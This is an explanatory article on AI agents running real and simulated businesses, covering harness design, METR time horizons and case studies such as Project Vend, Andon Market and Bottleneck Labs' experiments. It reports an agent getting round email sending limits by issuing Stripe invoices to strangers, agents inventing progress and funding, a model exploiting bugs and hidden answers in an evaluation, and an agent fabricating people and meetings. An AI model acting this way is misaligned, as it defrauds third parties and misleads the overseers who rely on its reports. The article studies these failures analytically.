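# AI agents with long-running goals in the real economy, and what happens when their plans are mistaken

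## What would it mean for an AI agent to pursue a long-running goal in the economy?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly using tools, such as email, a payment account or a web browser. Many agents do a bounded job, such as repairing a fault in a program or answering a customer, and then stop. Others have a goal with no natural end, such as running a shop at a profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this with a small office shop in Project Vend, and researchers have had other agents run simulated companies over months or years of simulated time. An agent with such a goal is running a venture, which spends money now in the hope of income later. The operator is the person or company that starts the agent and supplies its money and accounts.

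Business plans are often wrong. How an agent works from day to day strongly affects whether it can stick to a goal for a year and what happens if its plan is mistaken.

### A working day in a shop

An agent might run a kiosk that sells coffee and sandwiches on the ground floor of an office building. A part-time worker fills the shelves, and the operator put $8,000 into the account at the start. Some weeks in, at seven in the morning, a timer starts a session. The harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a schedule, combines the operator's instruction, a list of the available tools and the notes from the night before into one text. The model takes this text as input and produces more text. When the output includes a request to use a tool, such as one to open the inbox, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The agent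 spends its whole day repeating this loop.

The agent reads two messages in the inbox. The coffee supplier will raise its price from $14 to $16.50 a kilo on Monday, and a customer wants $6 back for a stale sandwich. The agent checks the stock (nine kilos of coffee, twelve unsold sandwiches from yesterday) and the bank account ($6,140, with $900 of rent due on Friday). It orders twelve kilos of coffee at the old price, pays the refund and cuts tomorrow's sandwich order from 40 to 30. In the evening it compares takings with costs and writes notes on what it did, why, and what to check tomorrow. The session ends and the harness clears the text.

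After that the model retains nothing of the day. Its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time, is too small for a year of emails and receipts. Anything it will need later has to go into external memory, meaning files or a database that a later session can open. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the situation to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before, and describes consistent progress across many context windows as an unsolved problem. Anthropic's remedy for programming work was to have one agent break a product specification into a list of tasks and a second agent build one feature at a time, leaving files that carried the context into the next session. An agent running a kiosk has no specification to break up. It has to keep working out what the next task is,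 and its reasons for choosing one course over another exist only in its notes.

A goal that lasts for months has to be kept as text that each new session reads. The instruction to make a profit is easy to preserve, because the harness can put it at the start of every session. The plan is harder to preserve. Suppose that in its second week, after one good Thursday, the agent wrote that sandwiches were the kiosk's strongest line. A session in week twenty would read that claim without knowing that it rested on one day's sales. Unless the note also records the evidence and the date, a later session can't easily tell a finding from a guess. Careless summaries can also contribute to goal drift, in which the agent's conduct gradually departs from the goal it was given, because each session starts from a slightly altered account of the kiosk's purpose.

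The harness also affects an agent's behavior in less obvious ways. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window, and engineers responded by adding context resets to the harness. It adds that such fixes rely on assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, which become outdated as models improve. So when an agent running a shop fails, the software around the model may be at fault, and a result from one combination of model and harness may not hold for another.

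### Three things people call autonomy

Calling an agent "autonomous" can refer to how long it runs, how much it may decide without asking, or whether it owns or controls money. The kiosk agent, for example, might set prices and place orders up to $500 without asking, while the operator keeps decisions about the lease. An agent with a payment card controls money that belongs to someone else. If an agent alone held the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, its control would be close to ownership in practice, regardless of who legally owned the money.

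How long an agent runs and how much it can do without approval vary independently. An agent could run for a year and only draft orders for a human to approve, while another with full access to a bank account could empty it in ten minutes. A long running time can also result from how the hours are counted. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous agent work as one working day. By that count, its agents reached 5.7 working days per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian ixbt.com article on the company's own figures. More than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once. Because much of the work ran in parallel, we can infer little from the total about one agent following one plan for a week.

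Money also matters because somebody has to pay the agent's inference cost, the cost of running the model itself. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, according to the same article. A kiosk agent would need far less, but its inference cost would still reduce the profit on coffee. If the venture covers that cost from its own income and the agent controls the account, the operator can no longer end the venture just by stopping its funding.

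### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how much agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

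p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, and b is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p(t) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p(t) is 0.8.

The 2025 paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the interval was so wide because the task suite had few very long tasks, many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses, and the best models were close to solving every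 task in the suite. METR later marked all values above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. According to press accounts, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a human about one working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) takes these figures from The Information, a technology news outlet, and gives neither a success rate nor an uncertainty interval. He also notes that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. The figure of one working week is therefore best read as an order of magnitude.

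Any single time-horizon figure has two further problems. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model had exploited bugs or extracted hidden answers. Also, the same proportional increase in the horizon can represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

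According to METR, an agent's time horizon measures how hard a task it can do, so a one-week horizon doesn't mean the agent can run a shop for a week. METR also notes that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A long stretch of work isn't always a long task either. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could be given to a thousand people. Much of shopkeeping consists of separate tasks like these. For example, today's refund doesn't depend on last month's. The plan is the part of a venture that is long in METR's sense, because the right price for coffee in June depends on what happened after the price change in April.

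METR's tasks are also more self-contained and better specified than most paid work, and a program can score most of them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. The November update included a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers. The researchers considered none of the results useful, though Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar".

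Data from real workplaces support the same conclusion. OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. If success falls steadily with task length, the agents would succeed half the time on tasks of around two or three hours, far less than a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses a stricter 80% success rate and estimates task lengths of about 9 minutes for Google's internal tasks and 16 for OpenAI's. His extrapolations from METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer. His figures involve his own adjustments, and part of the gap may also come from how task length is measured, since an insider can finish in an hour what takes a newly hired contractor most of a day, although Naam puts that effect at tenfold at most. In a smaller test at the research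 organisation Epoch AI, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch applies to its employees.

All of this concerns work whose result somebody can inspect within hours or days. A venture's results arrive later and depend partly on luck. Suppose the kiosk loses $40 a day on average, but daily results vary around that average with a standard deviation of $200, because deliveries are uneven and sales are very slow on some Fridays. If the days are independent, the uncertainty (standard error) of the average after n days is 200/√n dollars. After a month that is about $37, nearly as large as the loss, so a kiosk that breaks even could show a similar loss through bad luck. It takes 100 days for the loss to reach twice its standard error, and by then the kiosk has lost $4,000, half of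 its starting capital. The building, the supplier and the customers may all have changed in that time, whereas a self-contained test task stays the same while an agent works on it.

Training runs into the same difficulty. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer immediately. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. This is a reason to expect skill at running ventures to lag behind skill at writing software, though the lag may not be permanent. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable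 tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so we cannot infer the horizon for shopkeeping from the software figure alone.

### Five ways for the shop to fail

Five months in, the kiosk's account has fallen from $8,000 to $2,000. It is losing $40 a day, so its runway, the time until the cash runs out at that rate, is fifty days. The losses could have several quite different causes.

The agent may have a sound plan but carry it out wrongly, such as by entering an order for 300 sandwiches when it meant to order 30. It may also be working from a false belief. For example, it recorded in its notes that the building holds 900 people, a figure from an old brochure, when there are 350, and every order since has been too large. Or it may have the facts right but choose a poor strategy, such as selling coffee below cost to attract customers for sandwiches, although hardly any customers in its own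 sales records buy both. Conditions may also have changed, as when the plan worked until the largest tenant let its staff work from home three days a week.

The last kind of failure may not show up in the account balance. Suppose the operator owns the building and wanted a cheap place for tenants to eat, but instructed the agent to maximise profit. The agent notices that the nearest competitor is fifteen minutes away and raises the kiosk's prices. The kiosk does well financially but doesn't give the operator what they wanted, because the goal was wrong from the start.

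From here on, a mistaken plan means one that rests on a false belief, a poor strategy or conditions that no longer hold. These categories can overlap (the brochure may have been accurate until conditions changed, leaving a false belief because nobody updated the notes), but the distinctions matter because the remedies differ. An error in execution requires a corrected order and perhaps a limit on order sizes. A false belief requires someone to count the people in the building. A poor strategy may require a pivot, which changes the strategy but keeps the venture and its overall goal. Changed conditions may also require a pivot, unless too few customers remain for any strategy to work. An agent that mistakes a poor strategy for poor execution will put more effort and money into the same strategy.

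Three things could stop the losses before the cash runs out: the agent's own judgement, market feedback and human oversight. The agent can correct the plan itself if, during a session, it compares the results with what the plan predicted and revises it. Market feedback comes from customers who stay away, suppliers who want payment and, eventually, an empty account. Human oversight requires an overseer, a person who can inspect, correct, replace or stop the agent. The overseer must look at the kiosk in time and recognise what is wrong.

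## What has happened when AI agents ran real businesses?

The closest real counterpart to the coffee kiosk was a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Since that trial in spring 2025, agents have also run a neighbourhood shop, a café and several online businesses, most of them at a loss. Nearly every account comes from the people who set up the agent, and each describes a single run. We can therefore learn a good deal from these accounts about how such businesses go wrong, but very little about how often they do.

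### A refrigerator in an office

Anthropic ran the shop with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to manage. Andon Labs had already built a simulated vending business, Vending-Bench. The agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was nicknamed Claudius and managed the shop for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, it was told to make a profit and to keep its balance above zero, since anything lower meant bankruptcy. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees writing on Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. Its email tool reached only Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the part of the wholesaler, but nobody told Claudius this.

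The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes. One employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others joined in, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. It also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist.

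Discounts were the clearest case of a mistaken plan. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them remarked that 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it too willing to grant customers' requests, and also lists learning and memory among the main weaknesses of the set-up.

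On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have attended the contract signing in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The episode ended after Claudius wrote in its notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. According to the notes, the staff explained that someone had modified Claudius to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered. One false belief seems to have replaced another, and an operator could hardly rely on that to correct an agent.

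### Better results, for several possible reasons

A second report from December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much more successful business. It rarely had a losing week and had grown to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 had replaced the older model. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep a customer database, check prices with a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also required it to look up costs and delivery times before giving a quote, which raised its prices and lengthened its delivery estimates.

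Anthropic considers these required procedures among the most useful changes. That may be right, but it kept changing the models, tools and instructions over the same months. To isolate a cause, it would have had to run, for example, Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools or Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones. Employees also grew tired of pressing for discounts, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit.

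Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, which probably didn't help. The manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, set weekly targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it refused more than a hundred. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the income from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic concludes that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots. A separate agent that only designed and ordered merchandise did better, perhaps because its job was distinct.

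Phase two also depended on people more than one would guess from its sales figures. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a human checked every purchase. Employees delivered goods, stacked shelves, and stepped in when the agents were about to do something foolish or illegal. An engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for onions in January. Seymour Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which one side would pay the other the difference if the market price moved. A colleague pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958, and the agent cancelled the deal. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. After someone claimed, without evidence, to be passing on the votes of a whole department, Claudius announced that a staff member called Mihir had become the company's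 chief executive, and the humans running the project had to take back control.

In each of these cases a person noticed the problem first. The agents backed away from the onion deal and the job offer only after somebody told them what was wrong.

By then Anthropic's own staff had mostly stopped trying to trick the machine, so the company had reporters in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom test the set-ups from both phases. The agent ordered stock and set prices as before, with instructions to earn a profit. According to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), people there soon manipulated it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the reporters found creative ways to get things for free. We can't infer from this trial how phase two would do among ordinary customers, because reporters with a story to write are among the most hostile customers an agent could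 face. But the trial does suggest that the agent's good weeks in Anthropic's offices were partly due to customers there holding back.

### A shop with a lease

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market in Cow Hollow, a fashionable district of San Francisco. Unlike an office fridge, the shop had rent to pay and customers who could easily go elsewhere. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had instructions to turn a profit while spending less than $100,000. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, never expected the shop to be lucrative and opened it to find out where an agent fails.

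Before the shop opened, Luna chose its concept (a boutique selling books, candles, games and art prints), name and logo. It found painters and contractors on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. It also advertised for staff, interviewed candidates over Zoom and hired two people. Humans signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna struggled with, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so people at the company sort out the wages when Luna cancels a shift.

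Luna made several basic mistakes. It scheduled nobody for the opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute. It didn't always tell candidates that it was an AI. It bought too many kinds of scented candle. It also left too few staff on busy weekends until a discussion with the team led to a change in the rota, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

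The shop lost money at first. *When an AI agent opens a new store*, an account in a retail newsletter, reported that sales had reached only $2,000, and the shop had lost about $13,000 when Bloomberg reported on it. Luna estimated that it needed to take about $500 a day to break even. That estimate looks too low, because $500 a day is about $15,000 a month, and rent takes half of that. If the goods cost the shop half of what it charges for them, as is common in retail, paying suppliers takes the other half and leaves nothing for wages.

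After five months the shop reportedly had about $60,000 left and had taken about $20,000 in revenue, or roughly $133 a day. Its reserve had shrunk by an average of $8,000 a month. At that rate the remaining money would last seven and a half months, while the lease had 31 months to go. The money may last a little longer, because some of the early spending was for fitting out the premises, but the figures may also leave out some costs. The reserve fell by $40,000 and the shop took $20,000, so it must have spent $60,000 in total. If that included five months of rent, only $22,500 was left to decorate the shop, stock it and pay two people, so Andon Labs probably paid some of the costs with other money.

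The lease was the riskiest part of the plan, and humans signed it before the agent had sold anything. The rent alone comes to $270,000 over three years, nearly three times Luna's budget, so the venture could only survive if sales grew quickly or the operator put in more money. Luna described the problem quite well in *On Running a Real Business*, a post it wrote 13 days after opening. It reported rising revenue, consignment deals with local artists and a new book club, but reasoned that novelty would bring people in only once and couldn't sustain a three-year lease. The reported sales for the next few months suggest that the remedies weren't enough.

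### A café and a change of model

Andon Labs repeated the exercise in Stockholm with a café and an agent called Mona. Mona dealt with permits, hired staff, designed the menu and found suppliers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared in mid-May, about two weeks after Mona took over, which is too soon to say much about a business with perishable stock. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*, a digest of company news, reports sales of 44,000 kronor (somewhat less than $5,000) for an unspecified period. It also mentions that Mona accepted a loss on one event in return for publicity.

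High sales can hide a bad plan if the agent spends too much to get them. While Mona ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reportedly spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took about $9,000 in sales. That is about $1.67 on supplies for every dollar of sales, before rent and wages. Ingredients normally cost a café well under half of what it charges, so even if some of the money went on opening stock that would last for months, Mona had either ordered far too much or priced far too low.

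The operator then switched the café to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which reportedly made the opposite mistake and tended not to reorder. This isn't enough to conclude that one model is reckless and the other timid, because they started from different positions, and an agent that takes over a full storeroom should order less for a while. Under-ordering is also harder to notice than over-ordering. Wasted food shows up in the supplier's bills, but there is no record of a customer who wanted a sandwich and found none, so an operator who watched only the bank balance could mistake under-ordering for an improvement.

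In a rare example of humans responding to losses in one of these ventures, Andon Labs changed the model running the café but kept the café going with the same goal. In September 2026 the company expanded further by launching Pion, a platform on which other companies can have agents run a business. The agents have access to email, phone, browser and bank accounts, and a human need only set the general direction. The ventures already running on Pion were still losing money at the time, according to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian news report on the launch.

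### Businesses without premises

AI agents have so far had no better financial results running online businesses than running physical shops, even though an online business should be an easier test because it avoids rent, shop staff and spoiled food.

Bottleneck Labs, a research group, began with a one-day test of a single agent, described in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took over a small iPhone app called GutCheck, with its own computer, $250 in a bank account, a $100 payment card and an instruction to grow the business as much as possible. The agent started sensibly by checking the cash, the users and the code, and decided that the app needed customers more than new features. It then spent most of the day trying to reach customers. Bot detection kept it off Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying advertisements from Apple and Meta.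 With time running out, it paid a testing service $99.50 for 50 testers and set up the campaign so that they had an incentive to buy the app. It also sent many emails to existing testers and changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, finally making the app free. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing.

The reported loss for that run is $447, but the balance fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, which is exactly the price of the testing campaign. The remaining $347.50 is most likely the cost of inference (running the model). The agent processed 320.7 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so $347.50 would be about $1.08 per million, a plausible price when much of the text repeats from one step to the next.

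In August 2026 the group ran a larger second experiment. It gave seven models $300 each, with a computer, an email address, a bank account and a business account at the payment company Stripe, and told them to make as much money as they could, starting immediately. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that after 72 hours the models had sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. The only revenue was $5 that one agent had paid itself. The combined balance fell by $359.80, from $2,100.00 to $1,740.20, and etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026), a German trade report on the experiment, gives the inference cost as $2,833.35. The total, $3,193.15, matches the headline loss of nearly $3,200.

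The worst conduct came from an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 after it switched to selling reviews of people's software code, which it advertised by email. When it hit its sending limit, it bought a subscription to a second email service, which soon blocked it too. It then found that Stripe emails invoices to customers itself, so those limits didn't apply, and it sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350 to people who had ordered nothing. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that an invoice was a legitimate way to follow up on a free review. An agent running on Grok 4.5, which had been emailing people from a public thread for job seekers, also sent strangers invoices, totalling $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents after recipients complained, and it voided all the invoices.

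The Qwen agent changed its strategy inventively but never dealt with the reason the first one had failed. It treated the blocked emails as a delivery problem, though more likely people didn't want the service. The other agents mostly failed less conspicuously. One running on Meta's Muse 1.2 used a free trial to order 6,000 fake page views and paused for more than 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol spent $58 on promotion, which produced one $19 order that the customer never paid for.

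etailment relays Bottleneck Labs' conclusion that the models are misaligned and unfit to run a business alone. The invoices are good evidence for the second point, at least under those conditions. But the instruction named no limits apart from the money, and few honest businesses earn anything in their first three days. An agent that patiently built up a reputation would have scored zero too.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest in which agents devise and run their own online businesses, offers a larger sample. In one snapshot of 15 ventures, the agents had made 12 sales, and every venture had lost money. Losses ranged from $18 to $503 and totaled $2,742. The five ventures with the smallest losses had sold nothing, so their small losses mostly reflect low spending. Several ventures, such as Santa Picked Up, appear from their names to be Christmas businesses, so a single snapshot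 could make their results look better or worse than they would over a full year.

AI agents filled most of the posts at HurumoAI. The journalist Evan Ratliff was its human chief executive, with an agent called Kyle as his co-chief and other agents in charge of technology, marketing and personnel. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how the agents gave false information to each other and to Ratliff. The technology chief reported a 40% improvement in the app's performance on phones, although nobody had done any development work. Kyle claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment. Ratliff estimated that a tenth of what the agents told him was invented, and once a false claim was in an agent's memory, the agent treated it as fact. When Ratliff joked about a company outing, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages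 about venues and dates in two hours, using up $30 of credit before he shut them down. The company launched an app that has some users, but by May 2026 it had earned nothing.

False memories of this kind are worse than a simple mistake because they corrupt the evidence the agent needs to notice that its plan has failed. For example, a false report of 40% progress gives a later session a reason to continue the plan.

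Running Unattended is a more careful attempt by a single agent, Tally, which had $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000 in honest revenue. Its only product at the start was a $39 guide to running an agent like itself, so it needed 257 buyers. According to Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, Tally had had 24 visitors and no sales by the second day. It had also found another AI with a similar product and no revenue after about 200 days. Tally described this as evidence of the main risk in its plan, but decided that day 2 was too early to pivot and wrote down alternatives to review on day 14. Setting the date in advance was a sensible way to avoid both panic and drift. Tally also reported two errors in its own memory files and noted that its stop switch, a file named STOP, worked only because it chose to obey it, whereas its prepaid card and restricted access keys would limit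 it regardless. The entries from the second day are too early to show whether the review took place or anybody bought the guide.

### The ventures compared

| Venture and model | Money and length | Powers | Human help | Result | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Starting sum not given; about a month in 2025 | Stock, prices, customer service | Restocking and wholesaling | Loss | Sales below cost, discounts, invented details |
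| Project Vend, phase two: Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Starting sum not given; several months in 2025 | As before, with a browser, payment links and an AI manager | Approval of purchases, deliveries, rescue from bad deals | Weeks at a loss largely gone, on Anthropic's figures | Illegal contract, false election, generous refunds |
| Newsroom trial: Claude, both set-ups | Not given | Stock and prices | Reporters acted as testers | Reporters obtained goods for free | Gave in to manipulation |
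| Andon Market: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000; open since April 2026 | Stock, prices, hiring, rota, contractors | Lease, permits, legal employment | Reportedly $20,000 in revenue and $60,000 left after five months | Nobody scheduled for opening day, too many candles |
| Andon Café: Gemini 3.1 Pro, then GPT-5.5 | Lease and budget; open since spring 2026 | Menu, suppliers, hiring | Lease, change of model | Reportedly $9,000 in sales against $15,000 in supplies under the first model | Over-ordering, then under-ordering |
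| GutCheck: GPT-5.6 Sol | $350; 24 hours | Computer, bank account, email, app code | Set-up; a stranger posted on its behalf | No revenue, $447 lost | Paid testers to buy, mass email |
| Seven-model run: Qwen 3.8, Grok 4.5, Muse 1.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and others | $300 each; 72 hours | Computer, bank account, email, invoicing | Two agents stopped, invoices voided | No outside revenue, about $3,200 lost | $12,431 in unearned invoices, mass email |
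| Make Me a Million-Bench: several models | Not given | Choice and running of an online business | Not given | 12 sales, all 15 ventures at a loss | Too few customers |
| HurumoAI: agents on the Lindy.AI platform | Not given; no income by May 2026 | Product, marketing, personnel | Human chief executive and an intern | Some users, no income | Invented progress, runaway conversations |
| Running Unattended: model not given | $100; 60 days | Product, price, marketing | Accounts and payment card | No revenue on day 2 | Errors in memory files |

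### Good at the parts

Agents did many individual tasks in these ventures well. Claudius quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that a customer had asked for. Luna found and paid contractors. GPT-5.6 Sol worked competently on the app's code. Agents can also bargain. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French account of Andon Labs' work, mentions that in April 2026 Anthropic had Claude negotiate for 69 employees in a classified-ads market, where it closed 186 deals for about $4,000 worth of goods without human intervention. Anthropic ran four versions of that market side by side, and the employees couldn't tell that some performed much better than others.

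These are mostly separate jobs whose results appear quickly. Backlund said Luna could do each of the tasks of shopkeeping, but that there might be "a strategic element that's needed". Most of these ventures went wrong over what to sell, to whom or at what price, which fits the idea that agents handle separate tasks better than a long plan. Other explanations are possible, since most new human businesses also start at a loss, and few human shopkeepers could have covered $7,500 a month in rent with an unknown boutique. None of these trials put a person in charge of the same shop with the same money, so we can't say how much of the loss was due to the agent.

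### Costs outside the accounts

Published results omit inference more often than any other cost. In the seven-model run, inference cost nearly eight times what the agents spent from their bank accounts. It averaged $135 per agent per day, slightly more than Andon Market's reported daily sales. Even a fraction of that amount could turn a small shop's profit on its goods into a loss.

Human labour is harder to price. Anthropic's and Andon Labs' staff built and repaired the harness, approved purchases and talked the agents out of bad deals. In phase one, the agent was told that physical help cost money. Andon Labs also charged a fee for such help at the seven office machines it had installed by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). That fee covered ordering and physical tasks, but it would not have covered an engineer's time rewriting the agent's instructions after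 every mishap. Andon Labs also spent more than a year developing Pion internally. A single office fridge could never repay that investment, though the cost per business would fall if thousands of businesses used the same software.

### Who has checked the profits?

The only claims of profit concern vending machines. They come from the two companies that ran the machines, and no independent check has come to light. Anthropic published charts of sales and margins. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, Andon Labs says leading models ran its machine at a profit by late 2025, and Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better. Those statements are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view in December 2025 that the agents still needed a great deal of human support. They also seem to conflict with the losses Andon Labs acknowledged when it launched Pion, which the vending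 machines also run on, unless the shop and the café account for all of those losses.

The operators also gain from the attention. Anthropic sells the model, Andon Labs sells the platform, and Tally was selling a guide to its own experiment. Dramatic failures attract readers, so Bottleneck Labs had some reason to emphasise the worst behaviour, although it also published full records of what its agents did in the seven-model run. Publicity also affects the sales figures, since people visit these shops partly because an AI runs them.

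The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) quotes the founders of a biotech company as saying that an agent was coordinating a budget of about $500,000, five times Andon Market's, to build a laboratory. Its work included buying instruments and instructing contractors. The founders had already built two such labs themselves, so they should be able to judge the agent's work, but so far their account is the only evidence of how it is going.

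## How do AI agents fare over simulated months and years of business?

Unlike the real ventures, a simulated business can be rerun with the same agent and market, a different model, or one fewer competitor, to see how the profit changes. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) adds that mistakes in a live business waste real capital, mislead customers and can break the law. Its simulator can save a shop at any point, along with the agent's files and context, and continue from there several times with a different decision each time.

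The drawback is that an agent's results depend heavily on how the simulation's designers make the customers, suppliers and competitors behave.

### Vending machines

The original Vending-Bench had an agent run a single vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and covering a daily fee. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went into long digressions that the paper calls "meltdown" loops, and they rarely recovered. Although a run used more than 20 million tokens, the collapses had no clear link to when the context window filled up, so a larger window alone would probably not have prevented them.

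Andon Labs has since replaced this test with a harder one, in which an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists additions including suppliers that try to exploit the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Some early failures came from trusting suppliers too much. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that turned out to be out of business and overpaid for soda at $2.40 a can, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

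Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished with just over $8,000 on average, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. By September, GPT-6 Astra led the table in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $15,515 over five runs. The stated margin on that average is about $1,100, but it would have been far larger if one run had collapsed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, from six runs each. Opus 5.5 made less than the older Opus 5, which averaged $11,182, but the gap is within the margin on Opus 5's score. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's result, though this figure does not come from a person playing.

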